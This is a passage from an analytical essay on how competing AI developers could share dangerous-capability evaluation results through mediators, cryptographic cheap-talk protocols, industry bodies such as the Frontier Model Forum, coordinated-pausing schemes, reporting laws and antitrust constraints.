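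Broadcast is a channel that guarantees everyone sees the same message. Cryptography here means codes that the players lack the computing power to break, and a public-key infrastructure is a trusted record of who owns each digital signature. In the last three rows, the replacement is only approximate. A player might gain a little by deviating, but the players can make that gain as small as they like.

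Six developers can therefore withstand one deviator without further assumptions, but not a coalition of two. They could hide each report in a curve that takes three points to determine, which would keep it secret from any two developers. But if two of the six points were false, the honest developers couldn't reliably tell which ones without a seventh point. With any of the other assumptions in the table, six developers could withstand a coalition of two. Three developers can't withstand even one deviator unless they have a punishment, broadcast or cryptography.

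These limits hold "in general", meaning that below each threshold there is at least one game in which talk cannot replace the mediator. A group below a threshold might still manage without the mediator if it uses a simple rule such as "ship only if there is no alarm", but it would need a proof for that particular rule.

The punishment has to leave a deviator of any type worse off than in the equilibrium. This is a problem in the basic two-developer example, where a developer with an alarm gets 0 under the rule and can always get 0 by waiting. A suitable threat exists only if a rival's reckless release would also hurt that developer. The punishment would then be to ship regardless of the danger, as in the conditional-disclosure agreement described earlier.

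### When something goes wrong in the conversation

The thresholds so far are for Nash equilibrium. Geffner and Halpern (2023), in *Communication games, sequential equilibrium, and mediators*, prove that more than 3*k* players are also enough for sequential equilibrium, which requires sensible behaviour after unexpected events. Four players are therefore enough when there is a single deviator, whereas Gerardi had earlier shown that five were enough.

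The difficulty is what players believe when they receive a message that nobody following the protocol would send. A developer might conclude that the computation had failed and that its rivals were about to act on faulty advice, and it might then do better to ignore its own advice. Geffner and Halpern solve this with what they call paranoid beliefs, under which any small coalition assumes that others misbehaved only towards its own members and were honest with each other. The coalition therefore expects the others to finish the computation correctly, so its best response is still to follow the advice. A company's engineers might more naturally suspect a bug, although paranoid beliefs are consistent with the theory.

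Geffner and Halpern's protocol can also replace a mediator that makes random draws and gives private advice. Each developer first distributes shares of its report and of a random number. The developers add the random numbers, divide the sum by a number *N* and take the remainder, which works like rolling an *N*-sided die. The roll is fair if at least one contribution is honest. The developers use the roll to compute shares of everyone's advice without seeing the advice itself, then send each developer the shares of its own. Each developer combines its shares and acts on the advice. For the private draw that decides whether A, B or neither releases first, *N* would be 3, and two other participants could join A and B to reach the threshold of four.

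### What a signature proves

All these protocols rely on authenticated messages. In Geffner and Halpern's model, each recipient knows who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. An ordinary secure connection can provide both guarantees. A digital signature, which only the sender can produce but anyone can check, also lets the recipient prove to others what the sender said.

That extra proof matters most in small groups. Suppose A tells B that its result is clear but tells C that it is an alarm. When B and C compare notes, B can't tell whether A told them different things or C is lying about what A said. Computer scientists call this the problem of Byzantine agreement, in which soldiers must settle on a common plan even though some of them, possibly including their general, are traitors. The proofs that smaller groups need further assumptions build on this problem. If A has to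 sign its messages, C can show B the signed alarm and expose A. Signatures would also expose a developer that sent different reports to two pooling bodies.

But a signature can't show that a message is true. A developer with a clear result can sign a false alarm, and all the shares it calculates from that alarm will be consistent with each other. To check the claim, other developers would need evidence such as a log or a proof that a score is genuine.

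A signature makes it harder for a developer to deny later what it reported, so an auditor who found a false or concealed alarm could more easily justify a penalty. But a signed alarm could help a plaintiff's lawyer as much as an auditor, which makes reporting a real one riskier. Signed shares are less incriminating than a signed report, because no single share reveals anything.

Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a public-key infrastructure replaces trust in the mediator with trust in whoever vouches for the keys. This is a serious concern on the open internet but a minor one for six companies, whose representatives could meet and exchange keys in person.

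### When there are only two developers

Two developers are too few to meet any of the thresholds that don't rely on cryptography. In a plain conversation between two players, both hear every message, so they can't reproduce a mediator's private recommendations. *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk* (Vida and Forges, 2011) gives this as the basic reason talk fails when neither player has private information.

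The obstacle for A and B is the order of speaking, not privacy, since the rule gives both the same advice. Suppose A reports first, and B replies with its result only if A has reported clear. A has no reason to send a false alarm, because it would learn nothing, just as with the mediator. But B knows A's report when it replies, so if both results are clear, B can claim an alarm, keep A out of the market and get 4 instead of 3.

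Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, showed that players can achieve more with many messages than with one, even if only one side has private information. In this one-sided case, Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2023), in *The Value of Mediation in Long Cheap Talk*, find that a mediator can't improve the best outcome for either side if the listener has only two possible actions, such as shipping and waiting. It can still greatly improve the outcome for a third party affected by the decision. With three or more actions, a mediator can sometimes benefit both sides. These findings don't apply directly to developers A and B, who both have private results and both act. The findings do suggest that a mediator could be valuable to the public even when the developers see no benefit in having one.

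Vida and Forges show that two players can match almost any mediator if they first get help from an outsider who learns nothing about their types. The outsider privately gives each player a list of codes and labels, and secretly chooses one round of their conversation to be the real one. The players begin by sending each other their types in code. In each later round, they simultaneously exchange a coded recommendation and a label. If the labels match, the round was real, and each player can decode its recommendation and act on it. If not, the round was a dummy and they continue.

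Neither player can tell which kind of round it is in until it has sent its message. A player that cheats will therefore probably do so in a dummy round, and the codes will probably expose it before it learns anything useful. The other player then ends the conversation and punishes it. As in the larger groups, the method requires a punishment that leaves every type worse off.

The conversation can't have a fixed last round. Vida and Forges illustrate this with a game in which each player holds half of a secret. Each gets 3 if both work out the secret, but a player who alone works it out gets 6. If everyone knows which round is the last, a player can send nonsense in that round and still receive the other's message. If the real round is hidden, the conversation could go on for a very long time, though it ends with probability 1. Abraham and colleagues prove that three players who rely on a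 punishment can't always set a fixed limit either.

Vida and Forges replace one mediator with another, and they say the gain is privacy, because the new mediator never receives a player's type. A pooling body of this kind would hand out random numbers and hold no evaluation results, so its staff couldn't leak them or surrender them to a court. But it also couldn't ask for proof of an alarm, audit a report or warn a government.

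Two players can use cryptography to replace even this outsider, though only approximately. The time they need depends on their payoffs and, if there is no punishment, on how tightly they want to limit the possible gain from cheating.

### A mediator that speaks only in public

Developers could also keep a mediator but give it fewer ways to cheat. Lehrer and Sorin (1997), in *One-Shot Public Mediated Talk*, study a mediator that receives private messages and makes a single public announcement, with no discretion over its content. They compare it to an election, in which votes are secret but the result is public and is determined by the votes.

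Their first example uses a game almost identical to the earlier game of chicken, and produces the draw that favours "both wait". Each developer privately picks a random number from 1 to 4 and sends it to the mediator, which announces "red" or "blue" according to a published table.

| | B picks 1 | B picks 2 | B picks 3 | B picks 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A picks 1 | red | red | red | blue |
| A picks 2 | red | red | blue | red |
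| A picks 3 | red | blue | blue | blue |
| A picks 4 | blue | red | blue | blue |

A developer that picked 1 or 2 waits on red and ships on blue, and one that picked 3 or 4 does the opposite. For example, if A picked 1 and B picked 3, the mediator announces red, so A waits and B ships. Whatever number A picks, both wait with probability 1/2, only A ships with probability 1/4, and only B ships with probability 1/4. The same is true for B, so neither can improve its odds by choosing a particular number. A learns what to do from the colour and its own number, but learns no more about B's action than it would from a private recommendation.

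The mediator no longer has to make a random draw or deliver private advice, because the developers supply the randomness and decode the announcement themselves. The mediator could still cheat by announcing the wrong colour, but once both developers have acted, they can reveal their numbers and anyone can check the announcement against the table.

Lehrer and Sorin extend the method to any communication equilibrium whose probabilities are ratios of whole numbers. Each developer sends its type along with its random number, and the mediator uses a different table for each combination of types. The mediator must therefore protect test results again, and an auditor would have to see the reported results to check which table it used. The method is secure only against a developer cheating alone, so in a larger group two developers might gain by comparing their numbers.

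### Developers that stop responding

A developer might quit after learning the result but before the others learn it. Lindell and Pinkas note that no general protocol can prevent this when half or more of the participants might cheat, which includes the case of two developers where one might cheat. If one of four developers quits, the other three can finish without it.

The developers would need a rule for what happens if the conversation breaks down. *Implementing Mediators with Asynchronous Cheap Talk* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2018) considers two kinds of rule. Either the game assigns each player a default action, or each player leaves instructions in advance, like a will.

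In the running example, a default of waiting when the exchange breaks off would encourage sabotage. Suppose A has a clear result and breaks off the exchange as soon as it learns that B's is clear too. If B waits by default, A ships alone and gets 4 instead of 3. If B acts on its own result by default, it ships as well, and A gains nothing by breaking off because it still gets 3. The drawback of the second default is that after an accidental breakdown each developer acts on its own result, as it would without pooling, so one may ship while the other has an alarm.

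Delays make it harder to tell a breakdown from a slow reply, and messages that must pass through a legal department may be slow. If messages can take arbitrarily long, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues require *n* to be greater than 4*k* + 4*t*, or greater than 3*k* + 3*t* if the players accept a small error. Six developers could still withstand one deviator, because the stricter threshold requires only five, but it would take nine developers to withstand a coalition of two.

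### Collusion outside the protocol

The thresholds assume a limit on coalition size that the protocol can't enforce. If four developers hide their reports in straight lines, any two can combine their points and read everyone's results without the others being able to tell. Even a little private communication can matter. Abraham and colleagues describe a four-player game in which no group of up to three gains by deviating as long as its members can't communicate, but three players can gain once one of them can tell another a single fact.

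A coalition might also form without any agreement to cheat. If two developers ran their parts of the protocol on the same cloud provider's machines, an intruder there could get both sets of shares. Developers would have to count that provider as a possible coalition of two when choosing their threshold.

### Agreeing on the rule

The developers would have to turn their rule into software. They would need a single definition of an alarm, a default for breakdowns, a list of participants and a program they all trusted. Lindell and Pinkas warn that cryptographic protocols are extraordinarily hard to get right, and that a breach of privacy can't be undone. Once running, the program would prevent anyone from tampering with the rule without the others' consent, but it would also leave no room for judgement about a borderline result.

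Agreeing on a program also doesn't ensure that the developers will use it honestly. They could still settle into the uninformative equilibrium, in which everyone always enters "clear" and ignores the output.

Abraham and colleagues raise the objection that three companies in a negotiation could hire an auditing firm as their mediator. They reply that groups on the internet change constantly and may not have time to find a firm they all trust. This reply is less persuasive for a few AI developers that expect to deal with each other for years and have time to choose carefully. The developers could also hire a firm for a narrower job, such as supplying random numbers and vouching for keys, and might find it easier to agree on one that would never see their results.

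## Existing and planned bodies for sharing results

The Frontier Model Forum gives six large AI developers a channel for telling each other about dangerous capabilities. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this industry body in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its mandate is to set up secure ways for companies, governments and others to share information about AI safety. In March 2025, all its members signed an agreement to share such information with each other.

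### What the Forum's members share

The Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement is voluntary, narrow and open only to members. The announcement, *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, lists three categories of information.

| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that compromise a model's safety, security or intended function | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), poisoned training data |
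| Threats | Attempts to manipulate models or gain unauthorised access to them | Likely attackers, their methods, signs of an attack |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, hacking, model autonomy |

An alarm in a biology or hacking test fits the third category, but a clear result doesn't. If a member says nothing, the others can't tell whether its tests came out clear, it didn't run them, or it is hiding an alarm. In the running example, developers A and B both report whatever they find, and both can ship only if each reports clear results.

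The Forum also limits what members may do with the information. Its May 2026 policy brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, lists nine permitted uses. Members may use the information to improve their evaluations, safeguards, monitoring, threat detection and incident response. They may also use it to fix flaws in their own systems, train models more safely, do safety research and write internal safety policies.

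A member that hears about a rival's alarm can therefore test its own model for the same ability. Deciding when to release a model isn't on the list, although a broad reading of "internal policies" might include it. The list excludes using the news to catch up with the sender, the reaction that keeps advanced laboratories silent in Ding's model. But a member can't forget what it has heard, and its rivals would struggle to prove that the news had led it to speed up a project.

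The public knows little about how members have used the agreement. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* announced that members had "successfully shared" the covered information, and mentioned security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum has also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data on biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. It plans a trial with developers outside the Forum. The May brief calls the first year's results promising and says the sharing led to concrete improvements at member firms.

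Neither document gives the number of reports or an example of a dangerous capability that one member disclosed to another. Neither describes any way of checking reports or any advice from the Forum on how members should respond to them. Confidentiality explains some of this, since an example could identify the developer. A yearly count for each category would reveal much less. Without one, outsiders can't tell how many dangerous capabilities members have reported, if any.

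The Forum's examples suggest that information about jailbreaks is the easiest to share. A developer that hears about a jailbreak can try it on its own model within minutes, so a rival would gain little by inventing one. A jailbreak also reveals little about the sender's progress, whereas an alarm reveals much more and is much harder to check.

### The Forum compared with a mediator

The Forum's agreement resembles the open exchange more than it resembles the mediator.

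| | Mediator in the running example | Forum's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Every developer | Any of six members, when it chooses |
| What they report | An alarm or a clear result | Vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern |
| Who sees the report | Only the mediator | Other members |
| What comes back | Private advice to ship or wait | Whatever the other members share |
| How it leads to action | A rule that everyone knows in advance | Each member decides for itself, within the permitted uses |

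Forum members have not publicly promised to wait when a rival raises an alarm, so false alarms are probably a minor problem there. For the same reason, members may not stop when an alarm is real.

Members also have little to lose by withholding results. The brief describes sharing as reciprocal and dependent on trust, but it mentions no rule for cutting off a member that contributes nothing. The trade associations Kirby describes gave firms a stronger incentive to share, because only firms that supplied information received it.

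The Forum could become a mediator, since it already has members, legal agreements and a secure system. It would need to collect a result from every member by a deadline, keep those results to itself and return only advice. That would conflict with what it does now, because a jailbreak report is most useful when every member's engineers see the details, while the mediator's rule works only if a developer that reports an alarm doesn't find out what its rivals reported. The Forum would have to run the two services separately and keep engineers who work together on jailbreaks from discussing the test results the mediator holds.

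### Coordinated pausing

A proposal from before the Forum's agreement comes closer to the mediator's rule. In 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, considered what developers should do if an evaluation found a sufficiently dangerous capability. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
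3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models too.
4. The first developer, perhaps with outside help, investigates the capability and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes once the models meet a safety threshold.

A pause would cover training as well as release. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing related research. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause, or how similar two models must be for a failed evaluation of one to pause work on the other.

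They describe four versions, which differ mainly in who is in charge.

| Version | Who runs the tests | How rivals learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The developer tells them | The other developers, through contractual penalties | The developers together |
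| Mutual auditor | The auditor | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett think the voluntary version is the easiest to achieve and the least desirable. Developers might be reluctant to publish alarming results, and could design their tests to keep their models below the threshold. The second version adds a contract, but a developer could still break it and pay the penalty. In one variant, each developer would make its promise to the Frontier Model Forum instead of to its competitors. The Forum would require members to report every failed evaluation and to pause whenever it told them that another member's model had failed. Alaga and Schuett urged the founding companies to make a pausing commitment a condition of membership. No such condition appears in the Forum's documents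 about its 2025 agreement.

The mutual-auditor version follows almost the same rule as the mediator for A and B. All developers sign an agreement with the same auditor and let it test every frontier model they develop. If any model fails, the auditor tells the other developers, and everyone with a similar model pauses until the auditor lets them resume. If none fails, everyone carries on.

The main difference is that the auditor does the testing, so a developer has no result to misreport, which rules out the double deviation. A developer could still gain by ignoring the pause, but in the running example only if the market advantage *m* exceeds 3, the same limit as when alarms need proof. If the contract includes a fine *F* for shipping, the limit rises to 3 + *F*, so a fine of 1 would be enough when *m* = 4.

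An auditor also reduces the opportunities for concealment but doesn't eliminate them. It can test only the models it knows about, and developers train some that they never release, such as Anthropic's Model 2. A developer could also give the auditor a version that performs worse than the real one. Embedded evaluators would be more likely to notice a hidden model or a weaker substitute.

The pause on training addresses a problem the running example leaves out. If an alarm only delays releases, a competitor that hears about it can put more people on the same research while it waits. A competitor that has stopped training similar models is much less able to speed up. But pausing training is also worse for developers than the payoff of 0 in the example suggests, especially for a developer whose own model passed every test. Alaga and Schuett expect that a pause could cost a company millions or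 even billions of dollars in revenue. They think developers might accept the arrangement only if they trusted the auditor, the tests were reasonably objective and their main competitors also took part.

Developers might want to choose their own auditors instead of agreeing on one. Alaga and Schuett consider this, but note that auditors with different tests would find it hard to agree on a threshold. They also worry that developers who are behind might want to trigger a pause so that they could catch up. Such a developer would raise a false alarm to gain time, unlike the liar in the running example, who wants the market to itself. This would work only if the developer could keep working during the pause, for instance on models that the auditors didn't count as similar.

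Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Support was weaker for having one laboratory scrutinise another's work, which was among the least popular proposals, although more respondents favoured it than opposed it. Using an outside auditor avoids having competitors inspect each other.

In 2023, Alaga and Schuett could name only one organisation that seemed able to be the mutual auditor, ARC Evals, which later became METR. METR partly filled that role in early 2026, when it reviewed the internal models of four rival companies. But if it had found something alarming in one company's model, it would have needed that company's consent to warn the other three.

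### The planned Standards Authority

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body that would test the most powerful models before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that the body could also slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organisation that oversees American brokers, and expected the industry to provide most of its funding.

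The US government considered something similar. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that month that the administration was weighing an independent regulator with industry input. In September, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) relayed reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had advised President Trump against an industry standards body.

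OpenAI confirmed on September 15 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Most other public details come from unnamed sources. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cited such sources on September 24 in reporting that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) repeats that report without independent verification and gives the body's tentative name as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration.

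The most detailed summary of the report is in Chinese. 李, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, describes the planned functions and several disagreements about them.

| Question | Answer as of early December 2026 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Are the three companies working on a standards body? | Yes | OpenAI's statement |
| When will it start? | They hope for the end of 2026 or early 2027, and there is no news of a launch | Unnamed sources |
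| What will it do? | Support outside testing before release, set standards for incident reports, spell out how to carry out earlier voluntary commitments, and accredit auditors | Unnamed sources |
| Will it test models itself? | Undecided | Unnamed sources |
| What can it do to a company that breaks its rules? | Nobody has said | Press reports |
| Who will belong? | Undecided, but it isn't expected to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round | Unnamed sources |

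On this description, the Standards Authority's testing standards and accredited auditors would help a mediator compare and check reports. Its incident reports are less relevant because they usually come after something has gone wrong, and an alarm is most useful before a release. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the Authority would pool results by collecting them from one developer and using them to advise another. Hassabis's original proposal was closer to this role because it included a way to slow the industry down.

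The small membership could cause trouble too, if Dai and Merotto's finding about limited access to a mediator carries over. An outsider also has no reason to follow a standard it had no part in writing. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who writes the rules and whose interests they protect. (The word has a legal meaning as well, which antitrust authorities might take seriously.)

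### Government testing and the White House accord

The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests models, but 李 reports that some people planning the Standards Authority doubt the Center has the resources for increasingly complex tests. In August 2026, the White House finished a framework for assessing whether advanced American models can carry out cyberattacks. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Trump ordered the framework in June and that companies can choose whether to take part.

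When the government runs the test, a developer can't lie about the result, but if the test is voluntary, the developer can decline to submit a model that it expects to fail. A refusal might mean that the developer was hiding something, or only that its lawyers were cautious, and the government would have to work out which. To act as a mediator, the government would also have to advise each developer in light of the others' results, because a developer that hears only about its own model learns nothing about its rivals.

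On September 29, Trump and six AI companies signed a broader voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, it has four layers of oversight, and the White House is considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, was more critical and read the terms as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

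The accord did attract Meta, whose chief executive had reportedly opposed the standards body, and xAI, which isn't a member of the Frontier Model Forum. But each company's auditors and directors examine only that company. If they discovered that it had concealed an alarming result, its competitors wouldn't find out unless somebody had permission to tell them.

### Measuring capabilities and pacing development

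Anthropic's leaders have also called for developers to slow down together. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September by the company's chief executive, proposed three steps. AI companies would first host embedded evaluators, which Anthropic committed to do regardless of what others did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The last step would be to try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult and need government support.

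In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the proposal into five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI systems taking over the work of improving AI), and general pacing of the most advanced models.

A pooling body would tell developers to wait when one of them found a particular danger, whereas a pacing agreement would have them all slow down or stop at a point they had agreed on beforehand, even if no test had found a danger. Pacing still depends on private information, because somebody has to know how close each developer is to that point.

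Companies have begun to publish some of this information. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic released its own figures, and it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them.

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested pretraining loss as another measure and published OpenAI's figures for it, going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss reflects how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss is better. Pachocki proposed that each developer adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On December 4, Anthropic's chief science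 officer, Kaplan (2026), published Anthropic's own loss curve in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and remarked that "Labs rarely share this kind of data".

Here two close rivals exchanged real internal data without a mediator. They had little to gain by lying, because nothing yet depended on the figures, so the exchange doesn't necessarily contradict the theory of open exchanges, which might seem to predict that it wouldn't happen. If developers had to stop once their loss fell below a certain level, one close to that limit would want to report a higher loss than its true one. Fudenberg and Koh describe a secretly racing firm with the same motive to send a misleadingly reassuring progress report. An outsider would then have to check the figures before anyone could rely on them.

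Loss also can't replace dangerous-capability results. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit, and points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A developer could keep a model's loss above the limit and still make the model much better at hacking.

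The companies have been far less open about information that would help a competitor. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is good evidence that concern about competitors restricts what a developer publishes, even one that is campaigning for openness. It also supports the case for a mediator, because Anthropic showed METR evidence that it wouldn't show its rivals, and let METR publish conclusions based on it.

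Some critics object to letting companies set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but observes that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should regulate itself. The running example partly supports this suspicion, since a developer profits from a warning if its rivals slow down and it doesn't. A leader's call for restraint is more believable if the leader slows down first and lets outsiders confirm it. Anthropic's commitment to host evaluators helps with outside confirmation.

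### When the law requires a report

The two main state laws also require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days to report an incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours.

An alarming test result wouldn't usually count as an incident under California's SB 53, because the law defines incidents mainly by harm that has already happened. But the law also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer that found a dangerous capability in an unreleased model might have to mention it in those summaries.

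The AI Incident Reporting Act, a federal bill Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced in June 2026, would go further and make developers report dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have seven days from discovery to tell the Commerce Department, which would have to pass the most serious cases to congressional leaders within 48 hours. The department would set the thresholds after consulting developers and other experts.

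The Frontier Model Forum warns that such duties can discourage voluntary sharing, because a company will rationally limit what it shares if taking part in an exchange exposes it to reporting requirements. The Forum speaks for companies that would have to comply with these laws, and its brief gives no example of a company that withheld information for this reason. Still, the argument is consistent with the running example, where a developer with an alarm gains so little from reporting it that a small burden can stop it from doing so.

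The effect depends on what triggers the duty. Suppose reporting an alarm to the government places a burden of 1 on a developer, through scrutiny and delay, and telling a pooling body places a burden of 0.1. Let *h*, the developer's loss if its rival ships despite the alarm, be 0.5. The developer will then tell the pooling body only if doing so adds no more than *h*/2, or 0.25, to its burden.

| What triggers the duty to tell the government | Cost added by telling the pooling body | Does the developer tell it? |
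|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.1 | Yes |
| Telling the pooling body | 1.1 | No |
| Finding the alarm, and the developer obeys the law | 0.1 | Yes |
| Finding the alarm, but the developer would break the law if it could | Up to 1.1 | Perhaps not |

The Forum's warning applies to the second row. Moran's bill belongs in the last two rows because its deadline starts at discovery. A law-abiding developer would already have borne the larger burden by the time it decided whether to tell the pooling body, so the law wouldn't discourage it from sharing. A developer tempted to hide the alarm from the government would endanger itself by reporting to the pooling body, since the report would prove what the developer knew and when.

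Like any mandatory disclosure, a duty to report that begins with discovery can still discourage testing. With *m* = 1, and ignoring harm from a rival's accident, testing without pooling would be worth −0.25 to a developer after the cost of reporting to the government. Honest pooling would raise that to 0.2, even after both reporting costs. The required safety frameworks may help, because a company will find it harder to skip a test it has publicly promised to run.

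Congress's involvement could add to the cost, because a report that reaches several congressional offices within two days is more likely to leak.

A government that received these reports would have much of the information a mediator needs. But the Forum's brief describes incident reporting as generally running one way, from the company to the authority. Lawmakers who wanted developers to share alarms as well as report them could let the agency send advice back. They could also specify that sharing a finding with a pooling body creates no new reporting duty, so that a developer's obligations would still depend on what it had found.

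## Antitrust law and the resemblance to a cartel

A pooling body would collect secret information from competitors and tell each of them when to bring a product to market. Cartels have hired outsiders to do much the same. AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, organised meetings for makers of chemicals used in plastics, gathered their sales figures and helped them keep to agreed shares of the market. The European Commission fined it although it sold no chemicals itself, and in 2015 the EU's highest court upheld one of the fines.

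In the running example, a pooling body even has the same visible effects as a cartel.

| With *m* = 1 | Without pooling | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of launches | 1 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one developer launches | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Expected payoff to each developer | 0.25 | 0.75 |

Pooling halves the number of launches and triples the developers' payoffs. It prevents a launch only when the rival's test has raised an alarm, and the developers gain by avoiding losses, not by charging customers more. An outsider would need the test results to know either of these facts.

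In the running example, two developers with clear results have no reason to collude, because they do better by shipping together than by waiting together. In Aumann's game of chicken, they would want to agree to wait even when neither has found a danger, because their combined payoff is 12 if both wait and 9 if only one ships. Real developers could be in either position. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which an antitrust enforcer might read as a motive to collude.

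### What a cartel gains from a go-between

Economists have studied cartels with the same tools used to describe the mediator. In *On Communication and Collusion* (2016), Awaya and Krishna consider firms that agree on a high price but can't see each other's prices or sales. A firm whose sales fall can't tell whether demand is weak or a rival has secretly cut its price. They identify conditions under which firms can collude almost perfectly by exchanging unverified sales reports, but not without communicating.

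The method works because the firms' sales rise and fall together as long as they charge the same price. Suppose each firm's sales are either high or low, and the two firms' sales match 90% of the time when both keep to the shared price, but only 50% of the time when one secretly undercuts the other. The firms report their sales each month and start a price war if the reports differ. A firm that has cut its price no longer knows what its rival will report, so it faces a 50% chance of a war instead of 10%. This deters it from cutting its price if a war would cost it at least 2.5 times what it gains from the cut. A firm that keeps to the shared price reports honestly because its own sales are the best guide to its rival's.

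A pooling body could check evaluation results in the same way. When two developers' results agree 80% of the time and *m* is 1, a developer with a clear result gains 0.4 by sending a false alarm and shipping. The false alarm would conflict with its rival's report 80% of the time, compared with 20% for an honest report. A penalty worth at least 0.67 to each developer whenever their reports conflict, such as a suspension from later rounds, would remove the gain from lying. But the body would also penalise honest developers one time in five, when their results differ and pooling is most useful.

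Keeping members' reports secret from one another does not necessarily make a body less like a cartel than circulating them would. Sugaya and Wolitzky's *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (2018) shows that a cartel can sometimes earn more when its members know less about each other. Suppose that two firms have each agreed to stay out of the other's home market, and that breaking the agreement would cost a firm 7 in future profits. Selling in the rival's market brings in 10 when demand there is strong and 2 when it is weak, with equal chances. A firm that can see the demand will break the agreement whenever it is strong. A firm that can't see it expects to gain only 6, so it keeps to the agreement.

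The rule for A and B also works by keeping anyone who might cheat uninformed, so private reports and private advice are no evidence that an arrangement is innocent. A court would have to examine the content of the reports and the reason for the advice, which could distinguish a pooling body from a cartel.

### Exchanging results and agreeing to wait

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) explains that courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing and agreements to limit output, as illegal per se, which means they don't consider the firms' reasons.

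An exchange of safety information would normally come under the rule of reason. A promise to delay a release carries more legal risk, because it limits what the companies sell. Felstead applies this distinction to the versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. Voluntary pausing raises little concern, because a company that decides alone to wait hasn't agreed to anything. A formal pausing agreement risks per se treatment. The mutual auditor version, which most resembles the mediator, falls in between. Each developer signs a contract only with the auditor, but one developer's failed test still stops another developer's product.

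The rule for A and B doesn't require a contract or penalties, because each developer follows the advice out of self-interest. That probably wouldn't protect the rule from antitrust law. A cartel also has to make cooperation serve its members' interests, because courts don't enforce cartel agreements, and courts can treat an informal understanding as an agreement. Developers that joined a body knowing that its members would all wait after an alarm might well have such an understanding.

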